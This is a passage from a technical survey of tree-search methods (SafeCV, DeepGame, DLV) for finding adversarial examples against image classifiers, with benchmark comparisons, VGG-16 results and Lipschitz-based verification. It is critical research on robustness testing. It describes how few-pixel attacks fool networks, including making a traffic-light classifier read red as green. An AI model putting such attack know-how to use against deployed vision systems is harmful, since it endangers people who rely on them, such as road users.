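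At a million plays per second, exploring all of the estimated 10⁶⁰ plays for a small image would take about 3 × 10⁴⁶ years, and the tree is infinite unless the program limits the length of a play. Random guessing has the same guarantee, since it also reaches every image on the grid eventually. The case for tree search therefore depends on how quickly it finds good examples.

The theory of UCB helps little here. Kocsis and Szepesvári gave a proof that the chance of a wrong move falls to zero, but it relies on an independence assumption that does not hold, as Shah, Xie and Xu (2019) point out in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*. The rewards at a node depend on choices further down the tree, which depend on earlier results. Shah and colleagues repaired the argument for a different bonus, which neither SafeCV nor DeepGame uses. It is proportional to *n*^(1/4)/√*m* instead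 of √(ln *n* / *m*), where *n* counts visits to the node and *m* visits to the option. With that bonus, the part of the error that more searching can remove shrinks in proportion to 1/√(number of simulations), so reducing it to a tenth takes 100 times as many simulations.

Chang (2024), in *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, calls this rate "dispiriting" and argues that a simpler method is faster in the long run. That method treats each complete strategy as a single option and applies UCB1 to the whole set. It would be hopeless on images, because UCB1 has to try every option once before it can compare them. Chang also notes that, in the worst case, the time and memory tree search needs depend on the total number of states. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) reports that later work extended the analysis by Shah and colleagues to problems with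 chance events, which the image game with two cooperating players does not have.

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, show how long convergence can take. In their example tree, one move at every level ends in a decent reward and the other leads deeper, with the top reward at the bottom. UCB visits every node infinitely often, so it eventually finds the top reward, but it keeps returning to the decent rewards near the root. For a tree 20 levels deep, they calculate that finding the top reward would take at least 10¹⁵⁶⁸³⁷ rounds with a larger bonus than usual, and even longer with the standard bonus.

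The image game doesn't contain exactly this trap, because under L0 or L1 distance a longer play generally ends further from the original image and earns less. A more likely trap is a pair of pixels that changes the label only in combination. Suppose an MNIST digit has one such pair, and all other plays end after 20 changes. In SafeCV, random plays that begin with one pixel of the pair would earn about 0.052 on average, compared with 0.050 for other plays. Even after the program has visited each of the 784 pixels 100 times, the exploration bonus is about 0.47, which almost completely hides the difference.

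These results cover searches that always take the child with the highest value, so they don't apply to DeepGame's random selection. Random selection isn't necessarily a weakness. *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Boltzmann Exploration* (Painter, Baioumy and colleagues, 2024) points out that UCB is designed to limit the total loss from poor choices during the search. When the search runs in a simulator, only the final recommendation matters, and more exploration can improve it. This applies to image search, where a bad rollout wastes only computing time.

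The value that the search passes back up the tree can determine which move it settles on. Painter and colleagues tested an existing method, MENTS, that samples its moves and passes back a value with a bonus for variety. In one small problem, the first move offers either an immediate reward of 0.9 or a path whose best reward is 0.8. The path has many possible endings, so its value with the bonus comes to 2.74, and MENTS settles on the wrong move however long it runs. They then built a method that also samples moves but passes back the best value found below each node. They proved that its expected error falls exponentially with the number of trials, at a rate that depends on the problem.

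DeepGame also keeps the best result below each node, and its weights are never zero, so every move can be selected at every visit. Its answer is therefore correct in the limit. But it doesn't use the best result to guide selection, so the proof by Painter and colleagues doesn't apply, and there is no useful estimate of how long a search must run.

SafeCV's convergence claim has another problem, because the program commits to moves. Suppose it has played ten rollouts from each of two children. Through child A, one rollout found an adversarial example at L0 distance 2 and nine ended at distance 20, for an average reward of 0.095. Through child B, all ten ended at distance 10, for an average of 0.100. SafeCV commits to B and stops exploring A, though it may still report the example at distance 2 if it saved it. DeepGame would store the example at the root and could return to A at any time.

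Later moves can sometimes undo a bad commitment. With a fixed step size, player II can reverse an earlier change by using an extra move. In SafeCV's experiments, each move sets a pixel to 0 or 1, so a pixel that began at 0.4 can't return to that value, and every later example includes the change. This may be why the code has a backtracking step.

### Signs of a failing run

The most common warning sign is a plateau, where the best distance stops falling. A plateau may mean that the search has found the minimum or that it is stuck, and readers can't always tell which from the plots in SafeCV's paper. Wicker and colleagues plot the best distance so far, the distance from the current iteration, and the average over the last ten iterations. They treat the average approaching the other two as evidence of convergence. However, when an iteration finds no adversarial example, the program records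 the best earlier one instead. After ten failed iterations in a row, all three lines coincide, even if the search is far from the minimum. A plot of how many rollouts changed the class would be more informative.

When the L0 distance is very small, the program can check directly whether a closer adversarial example exists. If the best example changes one pixel, no closer one can exist. If it changes two pixels of an MNIST digit, the program can set each pixel on its own to 0 and then to 1, which takes at most 1,568 runs of the network. If the label never changes, two is the minimum for changes that set pixels to 0 or 1. Wicker and colleagues report two MNIST images whose two-pixel examples they confirmed to be optimal.

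Results that vary with the random seed are another sign that the search is not reaching the minimum. If three runs on the same image end at distances 6, 9 and 14, at least two of them, and possibly all three, stopped well above the minimum. The upper bound to report is 6, not the average of 9.7. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all use the same features and step size and so can miss the same adversarial examples.

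The search fails most clearly when no rollout changes the class. Every play then ends just past the distance limit, so all moves earn nearly the same reward. In DeepGame, the first term of every weight is then close to 1 and only the visit counts differ, so the tree search amounts to random sampling with extra computation. The limit may be too tight, the step too small for random moves to build up a useful change, or the target class too hard to reach. Raising the limit until some plays succeed gives the search different rewards to compare, and the distance of the first success can then serve as a new, tighter limit. If no play succeeds after the limit is raised, the network may be robust around that image, or random play may be too weak to find an adversarial example.

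## How close and how fast: results on small networks

Convergence theory gives no useful estimate of how close to the original image tree search can find an adversarial example in a few seconds, so this has to be measured in experiments. The main comparisons for SafeCV and DeepGame date from 2017 and 2018. They use small images (MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 colour pictures) and measure closeness by L0 distance.

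### SafeCV against two gradient attacks

Wicker and colleagues ran SafeCV on 1,000 random images from each data set and counted any wrong class as a success. They compared its average distance with those of two attacks that need the network's gradients, which show how the scores respond to a small change in each pixel. JSMA, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, uses gradients to rate each pixel's influence on the label and changes the most influential pixels first. The L0 attack of Carlini and Wagner starts with an adversarial example that may alter every pixel. It then repeatedly restores the pixels that matter least and searches again with those pixels fixed, until it can restore no more.

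| Average L0 distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 8.5 | 5.8 |
| SafeCV | 14.1 | 9 |
| JSMA, using softmax outputs | 17 | 25 |
| JSMA, using logits | 20 | 20 |

SafeCV needed about 1.6 times as many changes as the Carlini-Wagner attack but fewer than JSMA, although it used only the network's outputs. The comparison uses an improved version of JSMA; the original averaged 40 changes on MNIST.

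In the CIFAR-10 column, the Carlini-Wagner L0 distance counts pixels and the others count colour values, as Wicker and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Carlini-Wagner's 5.8 pixels could therefore mean anything from 5.8 to 17.4 values, and SafeCV's 9 values could be as few as 3 pixels, so the table doesn't show which of the two came closer. MNIST doesn't have this problem because each pixel has one value. Both ways of counting are still in use. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) gives the usual CIFAR-10 training limit as 120 pixels, or 360 values.

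The figures for the two competing attacks come from Carlini and Wagner's paper, so they were measured on different trained networks and possibly different images. Any attack gets lower distances on a network that is easier to fool. The MNIST network at least had the same layers as theirs.

The time limit is also unclear, because the table's heading lists one minute per image for SafeCV while the text gives an outer limit of 20 seconds. Wicker and colleagues say that JSMA needs several minutes per image and that the Carlini-Wagner attack is ten times slower than JSMA, but they did not time the three programs on the same machine.

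### Six programs under one protocol

In 2018 Wu and colleagues ran six programs on the same computer, using the first 1,000 test images of each data set and a ten-minute limit. They measured distance by the number of pixels changed and left out images that the network had already misclassified. Some programs record such images as adversarial examples at distance zero, which lowers their average distances. Leaving them out matters on CIFAR-10 because the network classified only 78.3% of the test images correctly.

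L0-TRE estimates a network's robustness under L0 distance and includes a fast attack. DLV is a 2017 verification program that shares several authors with DeepGame. In this test, it ran in a mode that uses MCTS.

| | MNIST: pixels changed | MNIST: seconds | CIFAR-10: pixels changed | CIFAR-10: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame (A* search) | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
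| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
| DLV (MCTS) | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV (MCTS) | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

SafeCV did much worse than in its own paper. On MNIST it changed four times as many pixels as the Carlini-Wagner attack and took almost three-quarters as long. The number of pixels it changed also varied more, with a standard deviation of 17.77, compared with 4.91 for Carlini-Wagner. On CIFAR-10 SafeCV was slower than Carlini-Wagner, and its adversarial examples were further from the original images. DLV matched the Carlini-Wagner distance on CIFAR-10 but took ten times as long.

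SafeCV's MNIST average rose from 14.1 to 27.96. The counting method can't explain the increase because the images are grey, and excluding misclassified digits can't explain it because the network got 99.36% of them right. Inexperience with the program is also an unlikely cause, since Wicker is an author of both papers. The remaining possible causes are the shorter runs, the settings and differences between the trained networks, though both networks had the same layers. JSMA's average also rose, from 17 or 20 to 33.86, which suggests that the implementation matters a great deal too.

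The second test also has weaknesses. The averages cover only images for which a program found an adversarial example, and the table gives no success rates, so a program could improve its average by failing on difficult images. Wu and colleagues also capped the Carlini-Wagner attack at 100 iterations, and a longer run might have found closer examples. Even so, this is the better comparison because the programs ran on the same networks and images.

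Neither test shows how much the tree contributes. Measuring that would require comparing SafeCV with a version that has no tree and picks pixels at random from the same features for the same length of time.

### Why DeepGame's result is not a result for MCTS

DeepGame found the closest adversarial examples on MNIST, but it used A* search rather than Monte-Carlo tree search. For each altered image, A* adds the distance from the original to an estimate of the remaining distance to an adversarial example, then continues from the image with the lowest total. DeepGame estimates the remaining distance by dividing the confidence margin (the gap between the scores of the top two classes) by a sum of Lipschitz constants.

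An estimate is admissible if it never exceeds the true remaining distance. With an admissible estimate, the first adversarial example that A* reaches is the closest one on the grid, but the search is slow because it must first rule out everything nearer. For this comparison, Wu and colleagues multiplied the estimate by a constant, which made it inadmissible and steered the search towards images with small margins.

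Suppose that each change adds 1 to the distance, that the Lipschitz constants add up to 10, and that the multiplier is 100.

| | Image A: one change, margin 0.8 | Image B: four changes, margin 0.1 | Continue from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 1 + 0.08 = 1.08 | 4 + 0.01 = 4.01 | A |
| Estimate × 100 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 4 + 1 = 5 | B |

The enlarged estimate leads the search to image B, which is close to a change of label. Whatever adversarial example it finds there gives only an upper bound. (Under L0 distance, even the original estimate carries no guarantee, because the Lipschitz theory behind it doesn't cover that measure.)

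Wu and colleagues did not run DeepGame's own tree search in this comparison. In their other experiments, one iteration of the tree search typically took minutes, whereas A* needed about four seconds for a whole MNIST image. A* has the advantage of using the network's scores after every change, while the tree search uses only the distance from the original image at the end of each play.

### Traffic lights, on screen and on paper

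Wicker and colleagues also tested the winning network from a public contest held by Nexar, a dashboard-camera company. The network sorts road pictures into red light, green light or no light, and was right more than 90% of the time. Each picture has 112 by 112 colour pixels, or 37,632 values. On 1,000 pictures, SafeCV changed the label by altering an average of 4.85 values, in 0.303 seconds per picture.

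In a second run, the target was "green", the most dangerous mistake at a red light. SafeCV succeeded on all 500 pictures that the network had not already labelled green, changing 3.23 values and taking 0.21 seconds on average. The average can be lower than in the untargeted run because the two runs covered different pictures, even though a targeted attack is normally at least as hard. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 95% confidence.

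These results are strong evidence that the network was fragile, but weaker evidence that tree search is effective. An average of 3.23 values is little more than one pixel, and on some pictures SafeCV found a one-pixel example within eight simulations. When examples are that easy to find, random sampling would probably find many of them too. Checking every one-pixel change to 0 or 1 would take only 25,088 runs of the network per picture. Wicker and colleagues did not run another attack on these pictures for comparison. They point out that a car's controller would also draw on other sensors.

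Another experiment tested whether an adversarial example still works after being printed. Lu and others had argued in 2017 that such examples are no cause for worry in self-driving cars, because they stop working when the camera's angle or distance changes. Wicker and colleagues photographed traffic lights in Oxford and altered the pictures to fool YOLO, an object-recognition network. They printed one altered picture and photographed the print from several angles and distances. YOLO mistook the lights for ovens, television screens or microwaves, but still recognized them in the unaltered picture.

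One adversarial example that survives refutes the claim that none do, but it doesn't show how often they survive. Wicker and colleagues attribute the example's survival to SIFT's stability under scaling and rotation, but this explanation is untested. SIFT's stability affects only where the changes are made, and the network's response to them could still vary with the angle. Testing the explanation would require many printed examples, some made with SIFT and some without.

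### Tree search for test coverage

MCTS can also be used for a broader kind of testing. In ordinary software testing, coverage is the share of a program's possible behaviours that a set of tests exercises. *DeepSmartFuzzer* (Demir, Eniser and Sen, 2019) applied this idea to neural networks, where coverage criteria measure which neurons respond and how strongly. The program adds altered images to a test set to raise the set's coverage.

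The search is again a two-player game. Player I picks one of nine regions of the image, and player II changes its contrast or brightness, or blurs it. The reward is the increase in coverage. The program applies the same moves to a whole batch of images, tries each root 25 times before choosing a move, and searches at most eight levels deep.

Demir and colleagues compared their tree-search program with two programs that alter images at random, DeepHunter and TensorFuzz, and aimed for about 1,000 new images from each. The table gives results for LeNet1, a very small MNIST network, under three criteria. The first divides each neuron's range of activity into 10,000 sections and counts the sections reached. The second counts how often neurons go beyond the range seen in training. The third counts clearly different patterns of activity in the second-to-last layer.

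| Criterion | Gain, DeepSmartFuzzer | Gain, DeepHunter | DeepSmartFuzzer images that the network misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of each neuron's range | 2.91 points | 2.34 points | 17.4% |
| Activity beyond the training range | 41.67 points | 35.42 points | 5.9% |
| New patterns of activity | 205 patterns | 29 patterns | 17.9% |

The gain in new patterns is large, and tree search also led on that criterion for the three other networks. In the second row, DeepSmartFuzzer's lead reflects the number of images it added, 1,003 against DeepHunter's 847, since the gain per image was the same. DeepHunter did better on the second row's criterion on a larger network, LeNet4. Under a simpler criterion, which counts the neurons that fire above a threshold, none of the programs raised LeNet1's coverage. Demir and colleagues note that the tree search, with no reward to guide it, behaved much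 like random search.

The comparison comes closer than SafeCV's tests to isolating the benefit of tree search, because the competing methods search at random. But those methods also alter the whole image at once, so part of the gain may come from working region by region. DeepHunter's code was not public, so Demir and colleagues wrote their own version of it.

It is still unclear whether tests with higher coverage find more errors. Demir and colleagues report the share of misclassified images only for their own program, so random changes of the same strength might produce just as many errors. They also cite a 2019 warning by Li and others that such coverage criteria can be misleading.

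### Sparse attacks in 2025 and 2026

Attacks that change only a few pixels are now called sparse attacks. Researchers usually fix the number of pixels and report the share of images the network still classifies correctly after the attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives recent figures, including some for Sparse-RS, which, like SafeCV, uses only the network's outputs.

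Sparse-RS uses random search instead of a tree. It starts with a fixed number of changed pixels, randomly swaps some of them for others, and sets each new pixel's colour values to 0 or 1. It keeps the swap if the network's confidence in the correct class falls, and undoes it otherwise. The paper's own attack, GRS, works similarly but uses gradients to choose the swaps.

| Network | Pixels allowed | Still correct after Sparse-RS | Still correct after GRS |
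|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 5 | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 10 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse attacks | 20 | 61.4% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, standard training | 20 | 20.0% | 17.2% |
| ImageNet, standard training | 50 | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, standard training | 100 | 1.7% | 0.9% |

Sparse-RS and GRS each ran for up to 10,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, Sparse-RS took 0.28 to 0.42 seconds per image and GRS took 0.14 to 0.17, on a modern graphics processor that handled 500 images at a time. In the 2018 test, SafeCV changed 9.19 pixels in 26 seconds on average. The comparison is rough because the networks and hardware differ. Changing ten pixels is now enough to fool a standard CIFAR-10 network on almost every image.

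Sparse-RS probably owes much of its advantage to the information it uses from each run of the network. A rollout in SafeCV or DeepGame keeps every random change, helpful or not, and returns only the final distance. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* calculates how much this slows an attack in a simplified example, where 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful and an attack that changes 20 pixels at a time must hit ten of them. An attack that picks pixels blindly and keeps every change succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. If it keeps only improvements, it needs about 300 steps. In the paper's experiments, making GRS accept every change raised the share of CIFAR-10 images that survived the attack by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points.

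Tree search learns slowly from averages over long random plays. Including the confidence margin in the reward would give it more information, as the estimate does in DeepGame's A* search.

Some current attacks use only the final label, as SafeCV's rollouts do. *RLGPA* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) starts from an image that the network already misclassifies but that differs from the original in many places. It restores groups of values to the original and keeps each restoration that leaves the label wrong. A small network, trained by reinforcement learning during the attack, chooses the size of the groups and the order in which to test them.

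Zhou and colleagues report distances as a share of all colour values. The table converts their medians into numbers of changed values, assuming 224 by 224 pixels for ImageNet images. Pointwise and SparseEvo are older attacks that also use only the classifier's predicted label.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, 500 queries | ImageNet, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| RLGPA | 8 | 60 |
| Pointwise | 18 | 240 |
| SparseEvo | 66 | 350 |

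A single iteration of DeepGame's tree search on an MNIST digit can take 25,000 queries, each of which is one run of the network. The gradient attack σ-zero found adversarial examples closer to the original images than RLGPA did, changing a median of about 4 values on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet.

When an attack can also use the scores, a few hundred queries can be enough even on a large network. On VGG19, a relative of VGG-16, *GreedyPixel* (2025) reports that its attack succeeded on 99.9% of images with an average of 477 queries, and that BruSLeAttack, which uses Bayesian search, succeeded on 99.3% with 391. But an attack that needs few queries doesn't always find a close example. When *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* limited GreedyPixel to changing 50 pixels on a standard ImageNet network, 42.2% of the images kept their correct label.

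Tree search is now rarely used in this field. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists evolutionary, Bayesian and reinforcement-learning methods in its review of sparse attacks that query the network, but no tree search. None of the recent comparisons above includes SafeCV or DeepGame, so MCTS has no measured rank among current attacks.

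Some work in reinforcement learning still treats an attack as a series of moves. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026) uses the current image as the state, much as SafeCV's game does, and trains an agent to change it. The attack limits the L-infinity distance and accepts the first adversarial example it finds, because the goal is to save queries.

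Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between RLGPA's learned planner and a fixed rule that always starts by testing the groups whose values were easiest to restore earlier. On 100 CIFAR-10 images with a set target class, the planner reached a median of 24.5 changed values and the fixed rule reached 25.5.

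## What was done on VGG-16

MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 pictures have about 1,000 pixels each. The evidence that tree search also works on a large photograph classifier is limited to four altered pictures that SafeCV found for VGG-16, published by Wicker and colleagues. DLV, an older program from some of the same researchers, also found adversarial examples for VGG-16, but it did not use MCTS. DeepGame's published bounds cover only MNIST, CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

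### The network

The VGG team entered VGG-16 in the 2014 ImageNet contest. The network sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Of its 16 layers with trained weights, 13 are convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the picture, and three are fully connected. It has 138,357,544 parameters, about 230 times as many as the MNIST network on which both DLV and SafeCV ran.

VGG-16 takes a 224 by 224 colour image as input, with 50,176 pixels and 150,528 values. Changing 100 pixels therefore affects only 0.2% of the image, compared with 13% of an MNIST digit.

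### How DLV searches

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, introduced DLV, short for Deep Learning Verification, which appeared at a conference in 2017. DLV can change pixels directly, but in most of their experiments it changed values inside the network. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, with one for each neuron. DLV alters some activations in one layer and checks whether the final label changes. It works as follows:

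1. Choose a starting layer and select the neurons whose activations are furthest from the layer's average. Huang and colleagues expected changes to these neurons to be the most likely to alter the label.
2. Set a range for each selected neuron, for example from 1 below its current activation to 1 above. These ranges define the region to search. All other neurons in the layer keep their values.
3. Move through the region in fixed steps. A step raises, lowers or keeps each selected activation.
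4. Use a constraint solver to work backwards from the altered activations to an image that would produce them. If no such image exists, discard the point. Otherwise run the network on the image.
5. If the label changes, stop and return the image. If it never changes, report the region safe for this layer and repeat the search in the next layer with finer steps.

The program also divides the selected neurons into small features and treats the features as independent. On VGG-16 it selected 20,000 neurons and divided them into 4,000 features of five neurons each. With three options per neuron, a feature has 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so checking every feature separately takes 972,000 checks. Checking all combinations of the 20,000 neurons would take 3²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁵⁴², checks.

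DLV's single-path search changes the features one after another in a fixed order, starting with the most prominent. Its multi-path search, the only one of the two that uses MCTS, tries different orders and can find closer adversarial examples, but it takes longer.

### When DLV's "safe" is a proof

Huang and colleagues prove that a "safe" result holds for the whole region if the search follows every possible sequence of steps, the boxes spanned by the steps together cover the region, and each step is minimal. A step is minimal if the label cannot change and change back between its two ends.

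A small example in the paper shows that DLV can miss changes of label when its steps are too large. The network sorts points in a plane by whether they lie above or below a curve. DLV searched a square extending 1 unit in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11). It tested the centre and eight points around it, found the same label at all nine, and reported the square safe. But the label changes in parts of the square between the tested points. DLV found one of these changes when it moved on to the first hidden layer and used finer steps.

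On real images, the smallest useful step for a pixel is one brightness level, so an exhaustive search is possible in principle, but hidden layers have no such natural unit. Huang and colleagues write that computing minimal steps is impractical and that even matching the steps in neighbouring layers exactly requires too much computation. Their program therefore accepts an approximate match, which weakens the guarantee further.

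### DLV's results on VGG-16

For VGG-16, DLV started in the second layer, which has 3,211,264 neurons (64 for every pixel). The 20,000 selected neurons make up 0.6% of them. Huang and colleagues describe results for two pictures of street signs:

- DLV changed the first sign's label to "birdhouse" after altering 6,346 activations, 0.2% of the layer.
- It found no adversarial example for the second sign with all 20,000 neurons available, and reported the sign safe.

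The paper also shows several other successful attacks. VGG-16 classified a boxer as a Rhodesian ridgeback and a Great Pyrenees as a kuvasz, in both cases confusing two dog breeds. More seriously, it classified a Labrador retriever as a lifeboat.

The figure of 6,346 counts neurons inside the network, so it can't be compared with the number of pixels that SafeCV changed. Huang and colleagues give no pixel distance, success rate or running time for their VGG-16 examples. For smaller networks, they report running times on a laptop of several minutes for an MNIST digit and between a few seconds and 20 minutes for a CIFAR-10 picture. Huang's installation notes for the code don't include the missing VGG-16 figures, and the search settings are in a configuration file. The code requires Python 2.7 and an early version of Keras, so repeating the experiment today would take some work.

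All of these VGG-16 examples came from single-path search. Huang and colleagues state this for the street signs in the main text and for the other pictures in the appendix. They used MCTS on much smaller images:

| Image | Search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit, 28 × 28 | MCTS | "7" became "3" at L2 distance 0.14, compared with 0.17 for JSMA |
| Stop sign, 32 × 32 | MCTS | became a speed limit of 30 after about 20 minutes |
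| Speed limit of 80, 32 × 32 | MCTS | became a speed limit of 30 within seconds |
| Street sign, 224 × 224 (VGG-16) | single path | became "birdhouse"; no time given |

Later descriptions obscure this difference. Kwiatkowska's 2018 conference talk, *Safety verification for deep neural networks*, labels the DLV work "search+MCTS" and includes the VGG-16 pictures. The label fits the program, which offers both kinds of search, but not the VGG-16 results. Wicker and colleagues write that DLV uses multi-path search and scales to networks such as VGG-16. Experiments support each claim separately, but no published experiment uses multi-path search on a network such as VGG-16.

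### SafeCV's four pictures

SafeCV used tree search on VGG-16, and Wicker and colleagues show four results in an appendix. Each move changes one pixel, so the number of changed pixels is at most the number of moves.

| Original label | New label | Confidence in new label | Moves | Share of the 50,176 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great white shark | Tiger shark | 42% | 113 | 0.23% |
| Crutch | Bakery | not given | 143 | 0.28% |
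| Ice lolly | Nipple (of a baby's bottle) | 30% | 241 | 0.48% |
| Pinwheel | Radio telescope | 21% | 287 | 0.57% |

These are real adversarial examples, and each gives an upper bound on the L0 maximum safe radius of its picture. The shares of pixels changed are small. For comparison, SafeCV changed an average of 14.1 pixels on MNIST, or 1.8% of a digit. But a small share of a large picture can still be far more pixels than an adversarial example needs. In the 2026 tests of Sparse-RS, the attack that swaps pixels at random, changing 100 pixels was enough to fool a standard ImageNet network on 98.3% of images. All four of SafeCV's examples changed more than 100. The networks and pictures differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much closer adversarial examples probably existed.

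Wicker and colleagues say their plots for these pictures show "clear convergence". The plots for the shark and the crutch cover 20 simulations. If a photograph has more than 20 keypoints, 20 simulations are too few to try each one even once as a first move. A plateau this early is weak evidence of a minimum, and the exhaustive check that works for two-pixel examples is not feasible for an example with 113 changed pixels.

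Wicker and colleagues give no success rate for VGG-16, no average distance over a set of images, and no result from another attack on the same four pictures. They don't explain how they chose them. They also give no lower bound, so the true radius of the shark picture could be anywhere from 1 to 113 pixels.

The SafeCV paper's introduction lists VGG-16 among several networks on which SafeCV can work with very limited resources, such as "less than a second" of running time. The sub-second averages in the paper's results are for the traffic-light network, which has only three convolutional layers and takes input images a quarter the size.

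In her talk, Kwiatkowska gives a more plausible time for large images. She reports that the method scales to ImageNet images of 300 by 300 pixels and often finds adversarial examples in less than a minute. Her slide doesn't include a success rate or the network's name. VGG-16 takes smaller images, so the claim may refer to another network or to images before resizing.

### Why the search can run at this size

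Tree search over image changes needs only the network's output for each altered image, which is computed by a forward pass. In the modified copy of *SafeCV* on GitHub, the user supplies an image, its class and a model, and the program queries the model during the search. Moving from MNIST to VGG-16 requires a different model and image, but no change to the search algorithm.

If the program checks the label after every move, the cost is approximately

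number of rollouts × moves per rollout × time per forward pass

The last two factors both grow with the size of the problem. The sizes of VGG-16's layers imply that one forward pass takes about 15.5 billion multiplications, roughly 2,500 times as many as the MNIST network needs. The four VGG-16 examples were also 8 to 20 times as long as SafeCV's average on MNIST. Reaching one of them therefore takes about 20,000 to 50,000 times as much arithmetic as reaching a typical MNIST example, though graphics processors are built for this kind of work.

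VGG-16 is harder for verifiers that translate the whole network into constraints. Most of its neurons are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a solver may have to consider both cases for each one. The convolutional layers alone contain about 13.5 million ReLUs, while the constraint-based verifier that Huang and colleagues discuss had handled networks with 300. A forward pass follows only one case per neuron. DLV also avoids encoding the whole network, by giving its solver one or a few layers at a time, but it needs the weights.

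The table gives example budgets for VGG-16, assuming the computer can classify 200 pictures per second. The last three rows cover exhaustive checks in which each changed pixel becomes black or white.

| Task | Forward passes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 rollouts of 300 moves | 6,000 | 30 seconds |
| The same, checking the label after every tenth move | 600 | 3 seconds |
| 1,000 rollouts of 300 moves | 300,000 | 25 minutes |
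| Every change to one pixel | 100,352 | 8 minutes |
| Every change to two pixels | 5 billion | 290 days |
| Every change to three pixels | 170 trillion | 27,000 years |

The first row is consistent with Kwiatkowska's figure of "less than one minute". The second row is possible because the GitHub copy of SafeCV has a setting for the number of changes per step. Checking less often saves time but can change more pixels than needed, here up to nine more. Even 6,000 passes is far more than the average of fewer than 500 queries that recent attacks needed for VGG19.

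These budgets are based on a search that runs only a few rollouts, whereas the published algorithms start one from every new child. If DeepGame divided a VGG-16 picture into ten equal features, expanding one feature would add about 30,000 children. With 100 moves per rollout, this one iteration would take 3 million forward passes, or more than four hours. A program that runs on VGG-16 in under a minute therefore has to sample only a few of the possible moves.

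That makes the search feasible, but the results get worse as the number of pixels grows. Wu and colleagues measured this effect on one MNIST digit by increasing the number of features DeepGame could change from two to ten. They ran ten iterations of tree search for the upper bound and 1,000 iterations of A* for the lower bound each time, and the gap between the bounds widened. They also proved that the time needed to solve the game exactly grows exponentially with the number of input values. VGG-16 has 192 times as many input values as an MNIST digit.

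### What was verified

The VGG-16 experiments show that falsification scales. DLV and SafeCV both disproved the robustness of a very large network around particular pictures.

DLV reported the second street sign safe. This is the only VGG-16 result that resembles a verification, but it doesn't meet the conditions for a proof, because the search followed a single path through the features and nobody showed that its steps were minimal. The result also covers only the second layer, whereas on MNIST, with up to 40 selected neurons, DLV carried the analysis through to the output.

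Even a complete search of that region would reveal little about the effect of changes to the picture. DLV held 99.4% of the second layer's neurons fixed, but changing one pixel normally affects many of them. A pixel away from the edge feeds into at least 576 neurons at this depth, because there are 64 filters, each three pixels by three. Most ordinary changes to the picture, including most one-pixel changes, would therefore alter neurons that DLV kept constant and so fall outside the region it searched. The result gives no lower bound on the maximum safe radius. Huang and colleagues conclude that verification with their method takes exponential time in the number of features and is prohibitive for larger images.

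L0-TRE, the fast program from the 2018 comparison, can produce lower bounds for networks of this size, though only very small ones. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) applied it to five ImageNet networks, including VGG-16 and VGG-19, in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. L0-TRE tries a range of settings for every single input value, then for every pair, and so on, rather than using tree search. If none of the settings tried for a single value changes the label, and the settings are close enough together for the network's Lipschitz constant, the lower bound is 1.

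For a VGG-16 image, the first round consists of 150,528 searches. With ten settings for each value, this takes about 1.5 million forward passes, or two hours at 200 images per second. The second round has 11.3 billion pairs with 100 combinations each and would take about 180 years.

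## What it takes to prove that no adversarial example exists

A lower bound on the maximum safe radius has to cover images the network has never been run on. To compute one, DeepGame searches the grid of possible images level by level instead of sampling it, and combines this search with a limit on how much the network's scores can change between grid points.

### Why tree search gives only an upper bound

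Monte-Carlo tree search visits a small part of the grid. More computing time lets it visit more grid points, but not the images between them. Huang adds in *Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* that classifiers are highly non-linear, so adversarial examples may lie in small pockets.

The distance the search returns is therefore only an upper bound, however long it has stayed the same. For feature robustness, the search doesn't even give an upper bound until it has found an adversarial example in every feature.

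### Lipschitz constants and confidence margins

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a class's score can change as the image changes. If the constant is *K*, moving any image by a distance *r* in any direction changes the score by at most *K* × *r*. With a constant of 2 and a move of 0.1, the score changes by at most 0.2. Huang notes that most common types of layer have such a limit, including convolutional, ReLU, max-pooling and softmax layers. The constant depends on the distance measure, so a constant for L2 doesn't apply to L-infinity.

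Suppose a network gives an image a score of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog", its second choice. The confidence margin, *g*, is 0.5. If both classes have a constant of 1, a move of 0.1 lowers the cat score by at most 0.1 and raises the dog score by at most 0.1, which leaves a margin of at least 0.3. The label can't change before the distance reaches 0.25. In general, the label is safe at every distance below

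*g* / (*K*₁ + *K*₂)

where *K*₁ is the constant of the chosen class and *K*₂ is the largest constant of any other class. This number is the image's certified distance. It takes one run of the network to compute, once the constants are known.

### From grid images to all images

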